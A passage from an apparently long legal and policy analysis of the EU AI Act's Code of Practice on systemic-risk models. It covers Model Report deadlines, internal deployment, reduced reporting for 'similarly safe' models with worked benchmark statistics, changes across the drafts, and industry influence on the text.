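### Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A Signatory that released a model in spring 2025 and still offers it would presumably owe the first Model Report for it by then.

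Later versions of an old model may also get the extra time. The European Commission applies the transition to such models throughout their lifecycle, which includes whatever the provider builds on the same main training run. A version released in 2026 and built on a model from early 2025 therefore seems to have until August 2027, even if it is much more capable. It is less clear whether a Signatory could rely on this under the Code, since Measures 7.6 and 7.7 include no transition period.

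Models first released after 2 August 2025 have no such extension, but the Commission invited companies that expected difficulty to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply.

### How long is a "reasonable amount of time"?

Suppose that on 5 October 2027 researchers publish a jailbreak that works on the company's model in 5% of attempts. The company had listed any public jailbreak with a success rate above 2% as a condition that would overturn its justification, so it must send the AI Office an update. There is no launch date to set the deadline, because the company did not make the change itself. The update "should" be complete within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the grounds for it, and the chapter gives no number of days. The five-day limit doesn't apply to completing the update, because it starts only when the company approves it.

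The six-monthly rule may not require an update in December, because the model can do the same things as in June and only its safeguards have become weaker. The company could claim the exception for unchanged capabilities, propensities and affordances. An official could reply that Appendix 1.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" under affordances, but the heading there also covers "other systemic risk sources", so the vulnerability may not count as an affordance. If the company is right, no fixed deadline applies.

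The vague deadline is less serious than it looks because it applies only to the report. Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds the risk no longer acceptable must deal with it, whether or not it has updated its report. If a criminal group uses the jailbreak in an attack, the deadlines for reporting serious incidents also apply. An initial report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. However, these reports mainly cover the incident and the response to it, and need not contain a new argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

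A short fixed deadline for the full update, such as ten days, would probably produce poor evidence, because the company would have to repeat its jailbreak tests, improve its filters and test the improved filters. It would be better for the company to tell the AI Office within a few days which condition had been met and what it was doing in the meantime, then send the full update when the tests were complete. The Office could recommend this in guidance, which would carry some weight because Signatories accept that the chapter should be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance on the Act.

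### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and cites METR's finding that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If staff at the example company had started using its model on 2 November 2026, they would have had it for 17 weeks when the first report was due.

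The AI Office would learn about some of this use later, because Measure 7.1 requires the March report to cover it, including any work the model did on other models. A model the company never releases might have no report of its own, but it could appear in another model's report, in the plans for the next six months. Officials might then learn that the unreleased model exists and what it is for, but they would not get its test results.

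Whether an internal model needs its own report depends on whether it counts as placed on the market. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a provider's own model does not count if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model does count if those processes are essential to such a product or service, or affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, a model that screens job applicants in Paris would probably count, while one that only tidies up meeting notes probably would not.

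AI research is harder to classify. An unreleased model that writes the training code for a commercial chatbot contributes directly to a product, but the company could argue that the model is not essential because its engineers would manage without it. That argument becomes less convincing as the model does more of the work, though neither the recital nor the guidelines set a threshold for when the model becomes essential.

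Pistillo considers a different argument more persuasive than simply stretching the phrase "placing on the market" to cover internal business use. It has three steps:

1. Companies seldom use a bare model. They build it into an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools.
2. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, and this includes supplying a system for their own use in the EU.
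3. Under recital 97, if a provider puts its own system into service with its own model inside, the model counts as placed on the market.

On this argument, the company in the example would have placed its model on the market on 2 November 2026 if staff in a European office had used it through such an agent. Its Model Report in March would be four months late.

There are serious objections to this argument. The Act leaves out models still in research, development or prototyping, and Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97's exclusion for purely internal processes also applies "in any case", which seems to override the rule about models inside systems and so brings back the question of what is essential. Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of internal use an open question, but suggests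 the Act could apply unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a company that lets only its own researchers use its most capable model can plausibly argue that it owes no Model Report. The Code's duty to assess risk is wider than its duty to report, because Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model as well as its sale, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the Signatory itself. A company preparing a model for release may have to judge whether its own staff can safely use the model months before it has to report that judgement to the AI Office.

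## Which models and companies may report less?

A company that releases a small, cheap model alongside its flagship does not have to repeat all the work. Appendix 2 reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which adds no material risk compared with a "safe reference model". To illustrate the intended use, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, imagines in *The EU Code of Practice* a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at once and releases all three. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do specifically for them. He calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

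Reduced reporting will matter more as training runs grow. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

### How a model qualifies

The company first needs a reference. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can be a safe reference model for a particular systemic risk if:

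1. it reached the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report
2. the Signatory knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, safeguards and other characteristics
3. the Signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model qualifies if:

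1. the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for it
2. it scores no higher than the reference on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk
3. the company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

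"Light-weight" seems to mean that the benchmarks take few resources to run. They must still be at least state of the art, and the company must run them under Measure 3.2, which applies the standards for rigour and elicitation in Appendix 3. The company therefore can't simply reuse its quick checks from development.

The third condition covers changes that benchmark scores would not reflect. For example, if two models have identical scores but the company lets anyone download the new one's parameters, users could remove its refusals, so the company would struggle to claim that the risk is no higher.

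In practice, the reference model will nearly always be the Signatory's own. Under the Code, a Signatory is assumed to know enough about another developer's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. For a competitor's recent model, it would also have to know that the AI Office had received the Model Report, which is normally confidential.

The test applies to each risk separately. A new model that writes much better code than the reference model but knows no more virology could pass the test for biological weapons and fail it for cyber offence. According to the glossary in the European Commission's text, the test also compares single versions of models, not all versions of each. A public version with strong filters may therefore pass while a less restricted version for vetted customers fails.

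### What the status removes and what it leaves

| Duty | When the company is excused |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Six-monthly updates (Measure 7.6) | The model has the status for every risk the company identified |
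| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | The model has the status; the Measure does not mention particular risks |
| Public summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | All the company's models have the status |

The rule on the public summary of the Model Report doesn't make clear whether a company can skip the summary if its model has the status for one risk, or only if it has it for every risk. Requiring the status for every risk makes more sense, since the summary covers all of them. Otherwise, the developer of the coding model above could skip its summary based on the virology scores alone.

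The company must still submit a Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. Under Measure 7.3, point 1(h), it must justify in the report how the reference model meets the conditions in Appendix 2.1 and how the new model meets those in Appendix 2.2. A useful entry would identify the exact versions, give both models' scores with their uncertainty, list the known differences, and explain why each is immaterial. The company must still update the report if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

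It is less clear how much of its own testing the company may skip. Campos expects very little testing to remain. In METR's example Framework, the developer runs lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays "within established bounds", and simplifies its reporting. It still fully assesses any risk for which the model doesn't qualify for this lighter treatment, and watches for unexpected behaviour. But none of the exemptions in the table covers the company's own tests, risk estimates or decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

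The Code gives some support for wider relief. Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, and the recitals excuse Signatories from duplicating assessments that are still appropriate. A company could therefore probably reuse the risk scenarios and much of the risk modelling from the reference model, but it would have a weaker case for omitting the risk estimate.

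### A two-point rise on a 200-question benchmark

Suppose the reference model answers 82 of 200 virology questions correctly (41%) and the new model answers 86 (43%). The company wants to treat the scores as equal.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3.5 percentage points for each model. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The rise is therefore well within noise, since two equally capable models would differ by at least two points about 70% of the time.

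But the same noise could hide a real gain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 12. If the new model's true ability were 49%, an eight-point gain, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing a rise of two points or less.

A company should not be able to settle the matter by showing that the rise is "not statistically significant". The glossary mentions statistical power alongside significance as a way to show that results are valid. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Here, a significance test at the 5% level would detect a true eight-point gain only slightly more than a third of the time. With a benchmark of only 50 questions, the test would detect the gain even less often, making it easier to claim that nothing had changed.

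Appendix 2.2 guards against this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for missing information about the reference. The margin has to count against the company, so that uncertainty makes the status harder to obtain. The Code gives no method, but one reasonable approach is to:

1. decide before the test how large a gain would still be immaterial, for example five points, and justify that limit
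2. calculate the largest plausible gain, which is the observed rise plus 1.645 standard errors (a one-sided 95% limit)
3. claim the status only if this figure is below the limit.

With 200 questions, the largest plausible gain is about 10 points, so the claim fails. It would fail even with an exact tie, because the largest plausible gain would still be about 8 points. The company needs a more precise comparison.

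One option is a much longer test, but it usually costs less to give both models the same questions and look only at those where their results differ. Suppose the new model gets 12 questions right that the reference got wrong, and 8 wrong that the reference got right. The net rise is still four questions, but the 180 questions with matching results no longer add noise, so the standard error falls to √(12 + 8 − 4²/200)/200, or about 2.2 points.

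| Comparison, with a two-point rise each time | Standard error | Largest plausible gain | Below five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, total scores | 4.9 | 10.1 | No |
| 1,500 questions, total scores | 1.8 | 5.0 (just under) | Yes |
| 200 questions, matched by question | 2.2 | 5.7 | No |
| 400 questions, matched by question | 1.6 | 4.6 | Yes |

The last row assumes that the models again differ on 10% of the questions.

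The five-point limit is a judgement. METR notes that benchmark scores don't clearly map to the capacity for real-world harm, so a company can't derive the limit from the benchmark alone. The company has to explain why a model that scores five points higher would not help an attacker materially more.

Some allowance for error is still necessary. A new model has to score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark. If a company ran 12 benchmarks on two equally capable models, and each benchmark was equally likely to go either way, the new model would score no higher on all 12 only about once in 4,000 tries. A strict rule would therefore deny the status to almost every model that deserved it.

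The choice of benchmark can matter more than the statistics. OpenAI's o3 tied with o1 on the easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test, so it would have met the benchmark condition there with o1 as its reference. It would probably have failed the condition on SecureBio's recommended format. A format on which scores have reached their ceiling is hardly state of the art, but the company is the first to judge which benchmarks are relevant. The company should also test both models with equally good prompts and tools, since testing the new model with weaker ones would make it look safer than it is.

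### Old references and small steps

Models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without a Model Report of their own. The chairs' statement named o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market that month. Each developer could use its own model as a reference without ever having shown the AI Office that the model's risks were acceptable. For these models, "safe" means little more than that the company has no reasonable grounds to believe otherwise. Under METR's example Framework, the company looks for such grounds in post-release monitoring and incident reports, which could miss a danger that nobody has yet exploited.

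The drafters had a practical reason for accepting older models as references, although the chapter doesn't state it. Without older models, there would have been no references when the Code appeared, and every minor release would have had to meet the full requirements. The loophole also shrinks over time, because flagship models should soon outscore the models of mid-2025, leaving those references useful mainly for smaller releases. An old model that the company still offers will presumably need its own report by August 2027, but a withdrawn one won't, and Appendix 2.1 doesn't require a reference model to still be on sale.

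Small increases could also add up. Suppose the company's next model scores 43% against a reference at 41%, the one after that scores 45% against 43%, and so on. After five steps the score is 51%. Each step looks like noise, but the total gain of ten points is about twice the standard error on a 200-question test.

This works only if a similarly safe model can itself become a reference, and the text is unclear about that. A reference released after the chapter's publication must have completed the *full* assessment. The phrase "exempted and/or reduced parts" suggests that a similarly safe model has not done so. If that is right, the company would have to keep comparing new models with the original at 41%. A company could reply that every model must complete the full assessment before release, and that an assessment with permitted exemptions still counts as full. On that reading, a line of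 models could descend from a 2025 release without an outside evaluator having assessed any of them.

The same problem can arise within a single model that the company keeps retraining. Because Appendix 2 compares versions, the company might compare each one with the last. Six-monthly updates would normally catch such a gradual change, but a model that has the status for every risk doesn't need them. The company would still have a general duty to update after a material change, but it would decide whether the change was material.

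The AI Office could close the gap by stating in guidance that the reference must be the last version to get a full assessment without exemptions. Until then, an official reading a justification under point 1(h) should ask for the new model's score alongside that version's score.

### What the relief saves, and when it ends

The time saved could still be large. A company that releases one flagship and two smaller models twice a year would need 24 outside evaluations a year if every model had to be tested on the four specified risks, but only eight if the smaller models had the status for all four. At 20 business days per evaluation, that would save 320 business days of an evaluation team's time. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and they would probably find more problems by spending longer on the flagship than by testing a weaker model that shares its safeguards.

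The relief also ends if the reference model turns out to be unsafe. When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another for the models that relied on it, or to complete everything it had skipped for them.

Suppose the company in the hospital case released a smaller model in July 2027, using its March model as the reference. When researchers publish the jailbreak for the March model on 5 October, the company concludes that the March model's risk is no longer acceptable. It then has until 5 April 2028 to find a new reference for the smaller model or bring in outside evaluators. That is generous, since a public call and a 20-day evaluation together take about eight weeks.

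Measure 4.2 requires the company to act as soon as the smaller model's risk is no longer acceptable, so it can't wait until April to deal with the danger. It may also have to submit an update before then, because the glossary counts safe reference models among the "similar models" whose serious incidents and near misses can require one. The six months are therefore mainly for completing the missing outside checks and paperwork. The weak point is that the company itself decides whether the reference model has lost its status, and Appendix 2 does not explicitly require it to tell the AI Office when that happens.

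### Smaller companies, shared reports and earlier filings

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, may give less detail in their Model Reports, but only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". The European Commission's list of signatories ranges from Google and Microsoft to small developers such as Pleias, though this exception matters only to small firms whose models have systemic risk.

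According to the recitals, smaller firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but Commitment 7 contains no such exemption. A startup with a model above the threshold must still report under every Measure. It could reasonably describe its training data in one page instead of ten. Omitting test results or the five random samples would be harder to defend, since copying five transcripts takes almost no effort. The level of detail should also match the risk, so a startup with a dangerous model should cut less than one whose model is far below its first risk tier. Smaller firms can ask the AI Office for support, including with outside evaluations after release.

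Firms that modify another company's model get a different kind of relief. Such a firm becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Even then, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says the firm's obligations are limited to the modification. It's hard to see how that limit would work in a Model Report. If a firm fine-tuned away a model's refusals, the change would be narrow, but the risk to assess would be that of the whole model.

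A Signatory can't cover several models in a single report just for convenience. Campos's three models would probably qualify, because officials couldn't understand the risk assessment for the two smaller models without the largest model's. A combined report avoids repetition, but it must contain the required information for each model and make clear which results belong to which.

When a company releases such a family on one day, the order of reporting matters because the flagship can't be a reference until the AI Office has received its Model Report. If the company sends only an interim report on release day, the flagship probably doesn't count, so the smaller models might have no valid reference for up to 15 business days. Sending the full report on time avoids this. If the company adds a fourth model months later, that model's part of the report should be due by its own release, not by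 the later deadline for ordinary updates.

Finally, a Signatory may refer to information it has already given the AI Office in other reports or notifications. For a similarly safe model, it could refer to the reference model's Model Report for the shared architecture and safeguards and add only the comparison. But the earlier filing may be out of date. If the company in the hospital case had referred to its March hacking result in its June update, officials would have read 14%, although the model scored 24% with its new tool.

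## How did the required detail change from the first draft to the final text?

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the Code. They published three drafts, none of which ever bound a company, before the final text of 10 July 2025, and the reporting duty changed each time. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, came out on 14 November 2024. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025. This section refers to them as the November, December and March drafts.

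The drafters dropped some of the Model Report duties and made others conditional, but they also wrote some out in much more detail. The common view that the text got weaker from one version to the next is therefore only partly true of the Model Report. LexisNexis (2025), for example, summarised the March draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations that gave providers more room.

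| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Enough for an independent assessment of the methods | Enough for the AI Office to assess the methods | Enough for the AI Office to understand what the company did | No separate Measure; the recitals call for detail in proportion to the risk |
| Evaluation methods and results | Results before and after safeguards, with uncertainty and limits | The same, plus any departures from scientific rigour | Elicitation for each evaluation; larger firms also explain its validity | All relevant results, five set topics and at least five random samples per evaluation |
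| Reasons for the decision | Any cost-benefit analysis | A clear chain of reasoning, and when it would fail | The same, plus a safety margin | A detailed justification, a safety margin, when it would fail, and how the company decided |
| External evaluators | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the company can't rule out added risk or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the search fails |
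| Updates | At least every six months | New risk assessment every six months; unclear for the report | After a material change | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models |
| Public version | The report, with redactions | The report or a system card, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | A summary, where necessary |

### From "assess" to "understand"

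The November draft required companies to write a "Safety and Security Report" for every model with systemic risk that they developed, even those they never sold. The report needed enough scientific detail for an independent person to assess the methods behind its results.

Commitment 5 of the December draft introduced the name "Model Report" and limited the duty to models placed on the EU market, although Measure 6.3 still expected a company to document its evidence in a Model Report before using a model internally. The level of detail had to be proportionate to the highest risk tier that the model had reached or that the company expected it to reach, and it had to allow the AI Office to assess the methods used. The company also had to explain in the report why the level of detail met both requirements.

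The March draft kept this structure but lowered the second test. The report now had to let the AI Office *understand* how the company had implemented its risk assessment and safeguards. An official reading the thin entry for the invented virology test could understand that the company had run a benchmark and compared the result with experts, but could not assess the method, because the entry left out the refusals and the two higher scores. The entry would clearly have failed the December test, but a company could have argued that it passed the March one.

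The final text has no Measure on the level of detail and relies instead on a list of required items, supported by a recital on proportionality. A list is easier to check than a general standard, but it covers only the omissions its drafters anticipated. An official who receives a Model Report with little detail now has to identify a missing item or argue that the justification isn't "detailed". Under the December draft, it would have been enough to show that nobody could assess the method from what the company had written.

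The December draft also described when a company could provide less detail. As an example of reasoning that might suffice, a company could argue that its model was both significantly behind the state of the art and substantially similar to models already on the EU market. This example was generous because it did not require the existing models to be safe or to be the company's own, so a company could have pointed to a competitor's model with poor safeguards.

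The same draft defined "similar models" more strictly in its Commitment on collecting evidence. The models' architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and other features had to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. A company in doubt could ask the AI Office. This definition governed how deeply a company had to test its model, and the draft did not explicitly apply it to the length of the report.

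### The numerical indicators

The drafters originally planned to put "key performance indicators" underneath each duty, so that a company could measure whether it had complied. The November draft described this structure but had no indicators yet for the safety duties. The December draft had dozens, all labelled "potential". These are some of the ones that would have affected a Model Report most:

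| What the indicator measured | Target |
|---|---|
| Identified risks for which the report compares the model with and without safeguards | 100% |
| Evaluations with reported uncertainty | 100% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that the company repeats every six months | 100% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% |
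| Engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest risk tier, relative to the largest non-safety project | 75% |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that someone has reproduced | 50% |

Only two indicators came under Commitment 5. One is in the first row of the table. The other, which had no target, counted how many of the company's departures from rigour came with a detailed technical description and an assessment of their effect on the results. The rest came under the Commitments on evidence and on assessing risk throughout a model's life.

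Some of the targets were very demanding. To meet the elicitation target, a company whose largest research project took 20,000 engineering hours would apparently have needed to put about 15,000 hours into drawing out its model's most dangerous abilities. The final text sets no such ratio.

A company could improve these percentages by reporting less. Suppose it used ten evaluations for its highest risk tier and six were state of the art. It would score 60% and miss the 80% target. If it left three of the weaker evaluations out of the report, it would score six out of seven, or 86%, but officials would know less. The final text instead requires all relevant results.

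The indicators also measured only whether something was present, not its quality. The company in the invented hospital case would have scored 100% for that risk because it compared its model with and without safeguards, even though it confused attempts with groups.

The March draft removed all the indicators. The drafters wrote that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final text. They explained in more detail why they removed one indicator from the December draft, which had called for an average of two kinds of evidence from outside the model, such as literature reviews, for the highest risk tier. They concluded that it was vulnerable to "specification gaming", or meeting the wording of a target while missing its purpose, because two superficial literature reviews would have satisfied it.

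Of the indicators that were dropped, the one on uncertainty was the most useful. A company could also have reached 100% on it by deleting evaluations, but every score left in the report would have come with its margin of error. The March draft replaced the target with a requirement to explain in writing the uncertainty in the evaluation results and the limits of the methods. Point 1(e) of the final Measure 7.3 contains neither the target nor the requirement.

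### Duties that disappeared

Under the November draft, a company had to send the AI Office the same report it used internally to decide whether to release the model. Critics argued that this was onerous and could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff researched systemic risks. The drafters found this persuasive and removed the rule in December. As a result, officials can no longer assume that the people who approved a release saw the evidence in the Model Report, and have to rely on the company's description of how it decided.

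Each new version also let companies report to officials later. The November draft required a company to send its report before making the decision that the report supported. The December draft required the report by the day of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final text drops that encouragement from its deadline for the Model Report and adds a possible delay of 15 business days, which neither 2024 draft contained. For the model that the invented hospital company releases on 1 March 2027, the December draft would have encouraged a report by 15 February. Under the final text, the full report may arrive as late as 22 March, five weeks after that.

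The March draft partly made up for this with a separate document, a "model-specific adequacy assessment". A company had to send it to the AI Office within four weeks of giving notice that a model would meet the legal threshold. It covered:

- the techniques and assets that the company planned to use, including other AI models
- the systemic risks it had identified
- forecasts of the model's capabilities and risk tier
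- all the risk analysis results available so far
- the planned tests and safeguards
- any risks that might arise during development itself.

The hospital company notified the Commission on 15 June 2026, so this document would have been due by 13 July, 33 weeks before the release. It would have contained mostly plans and forecasts, since training had not started. The company would have had to update it at training milestones if the model posed significant risks during development, something material had changed, and at least 12 weeks had passed since the last assessment. The drafters' examples of significant risks included AI making the company's researchers five times as productive.

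The final text does not include this document. A company still has to confirm its general Framework within four weeks of the notification, but it doesn't have to report on the particular model until release. Part of the document seems to have moved into the six-month plans in Measure 7.3. The wording is close to the March draft's, but it now describes the model's further development after release. The document is probably the most important deletion for anyone worried about models that stay inside the company.

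Point 1(e) of the final text also omits two explanations of test quality that earlier drafts required. The December draft allowed a company to run less rigorous evaluations where appropriate, for example in exploratory research, as long as it documented and explained each departure. The March draft also required the company to give its reasons for the lower rigour and the consequences for the evaluation. In addition, it required larger companies to explain each evaluation's internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and why it counted as state of the art. The final text instead requires the evaluations themselves to be rigorous. Under the recitals of the final chapter, a company may often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. This arguably raises the standard, but a company whose test falls below it no longer has a clear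 duty to say so.

The drafters also dropped several provisions that would have made reports comparable. The November draft required companies sharing results with the AI Office to use an "easily comparable format". The December draft provided for reporting templates to make it easier to compare providers and analyse their data automatically. It also asked companies to define risk tiers, where possible, on a fixed scale common to all Signatories. The drafters removed the common scale in March because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. They also removed "portability", meaning that other researchers can easily run the same evaluation, from the qualities that a company had to explain. In 2026, GovAI complained that officials cannot compare biological evaluations across providers, a problem that the 2024 drafts had tried to address.

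A smaller deletion concerns people who test a model after release. The December draft required a company to include in its Model Report any reports these testers submitted, and the March draft required it to add relevant new ones to each update. Measure 7.4 of the final text covers only reports from before release. The December draft also required a company to say in the report if it disagreed with an outside assessor's conclusions, but Measure 7.4 does not.

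### Duties that became conditional

The Code required companies to publish less in each successive version. The November draft committed them to publish their reports, with redactions where publication would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The December draft let companies publish a system card or similar document instead, and an indicator suggested doing so within five days of release. The March draft covered only information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks, and only "where necessary" to assess or mitigate them. The final text reduced this to a summary and exempted similarly safe models.

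The similarly-safe test took a less direct route. In November, it was one remark in brackets, which noted that knowledge of "very similar models" might reduce the depth of evaluation needed. The December draft defined similarity by what most safety researchers would expect, which was strict but hard to verify without a survey. In March the drafters replaced this with a test for "safely derived models". To pass, a model had to come directly from a model that had already been through the Code's full process. For instance, the company might have:

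- distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate the larger one)
- quantised it (stored its parameters with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run)
- fine-tuned it for a particular purpose.

The new model also had to score no higher than the original on general benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and include no changes intended to increase its general capabilities or weaken its safeguards. The drafters warned that an overly broad definition could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback.

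The final text drops the March draft's requirement that the new model be derived from the reference model. Campos's hypothetical developer could therefore claim the status for its two smaller models even if it had not made them from the large one. The final text also accepts reference models from before July 2025 that never went through the Code's process, and it lets a company disregard minor gains in capability. On these points it is looser than the March draft, but it is still stricter than the December example, which would have let a company point to any similar model on the market without running a benchmark.

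The rule on outside evaluators moved in the other direction. The November draft called for "sufficient" independent testing before deployment, possibly by the AI Office itself, without defining "sufficient". The December draft required outside assessors for a risk only if the company lacked the expertise to assess it, or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, including other companies' models. A company with enough expertise could therefore have avoided outside testing if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model there.

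From March, outside assessment was required unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". The final text also requires it by default, with exceptions for models that pass the similarly-safe test and for a failed search for an assessor. The December draft already had the failed-search exception, which required a "good faith effort". The final text makes this more concrete by giving a public call as an example.

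The final rule on updating reports is weaker than the November draft's but stronger than the March draft's. Under the November draft, a company had to revisit its risk assessment and update its report at least every six months for any model with systemic risk that it had deployed. The December draft kept the six-monthly assessment, but Commitment 5 didn't mention updating the report, and readers disagreed about whether that was required. The March draft dropped the fixed interval and required an update only if the company had reason to believe that a material change had undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The final text keeps that trigger and restores the six-month interval for models that are among the company's most capable, with exceptions.

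The November and December drafts both required a company to compare the risk with and without safeguards. The March draft required this only "as appropriate", because a company can't always remove its safeguards, for example if it built them into the model's first stage of training. The final text, in July, made the duty unconditional again, but replaced the case without safeguards with the fully elicited model, which a company can test even when it can't remove some safeguards.

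### Duties that became more specific

The requirements for describing evaluations changed most. The December draft asked for "the results of risk assessment" and used the two tests on the level of detail to determine the rest. A company could read that as covering every score or only its conclusions. The March draft required companies to describe the elicitation for each evaluation. The final text added the other topics in point 1(e), such as scoring and comparisons with human baselines.

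None of the three drafts listed the five random samples among the report's contents. The samples are the only part of the evidence on evaluations that the company does not summarise or interpret first. Under the December draft, a company could have written a misleading description of its virology test and still complied with every indicator in the table above. Under the final text, it would also have to send transcripts, which would probably show the refusals.

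Several other items also became more precise:

| Topic | Earlier wording | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Not among the report's contents in 2024; the March draft asked for a specification, such as the principles that the model should follow | Also covers conflicts between principles and the system prompt |
| Evaluation teams | No access details in Commitment 5 in December; the March draft asked for qualifications, access and resources | Access and resources |
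| Changes to the risk landscape | "High-level details" of algorithmic improvements in December | Four examples, including less readable reasoning and training across many sites |
| When to update | General examples in March, such as serious incidents or changed capabilities | Also covers any condition that the company itself listed as overturning its justification |

The change in the last row is a clear improvement. The December draft already required a company to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold, but Commitment 5 set out no consequence if one of those conditions occurred. In the final text, the occurrence of such a condition is a reason to update the report.

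The duties of small and large companies are also more alike in the final text than in the March draft. That draft required five items only from larger companies, including the explanations of validity and the results of open-ended red-teaming, so a startup with a dangerous model could have left them out. The final text has no list of items that only larger companies must report.

Removing the cost-benefit analysis from the report made the Code stricter. Under the November draft, a company could set conditions for continuing with a model that it would otherwise have stopped, and a cost-benefit analysis was one way to meet them. If the company used one, the report had to include it. The December draft only encouraged companies to consider benefits, and the March draft limited the reasoning to whether the safeguards were adequate. The final rules on accepting risk leave benefits out, so a company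 that relies on benefits to justify continuing has less support in the text than it would have had in 2024.

### The hospital model under each text

The invented hospital case shows the combined effect of these changes. Each version of the text would have given officials a different chance to notice that the jailbreak test counted attempts instead of groups.

Under the November draft, the AI Office would have received the company's internal report before the release decision, with enough scientific detail to assess the methods. An official who read it carefully would probably have found the mistake while the company could still fix it. But the draft specified so little about what to include that the company might have described the test in one sentence and claimed this was enough.

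Under the December draft, the report could have arrived on release day. It needed a "clear chain of reasoning" between the evidence and the safety claim, and that reasoning fails at the jailbreak test. The March draft kept this requirement and added the safety margin. Officials would also have known about the hacking abilities forecast for the model since the previous July, so they could have asked early how the company planned to test its safeguards.

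Under the final text, the account of the jailbreak test may arrive three weeks after release. Officials can then check it more closely than under any of the drafts, because they can compare the description with actual transcripts. The company will also send them an update by September, unless an exception applies. Under the March draft, a company that improved its model's hacking ability in small steps would not have had to send an update unless it concluded that the change was material.

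## Did industry pressure cause those changes?

Microsoft, Google and other companies asked for lighter reporting duties and got some of what they wanted. Judging by the public evidence, they probably influenced a few of the changes. But they lost the argument over outside evaluators, and the final text contains duties that none of them is known to have requested.

### How the drafters worked

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups, starting in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) puts the number of stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia at nearly 1,000. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, counts nearly 400 approved organisations.

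Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten.

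Separate workshops can be justified, because developers know best whether a proposed test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Office to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. The missing minutes are harder to defend, because the other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard.

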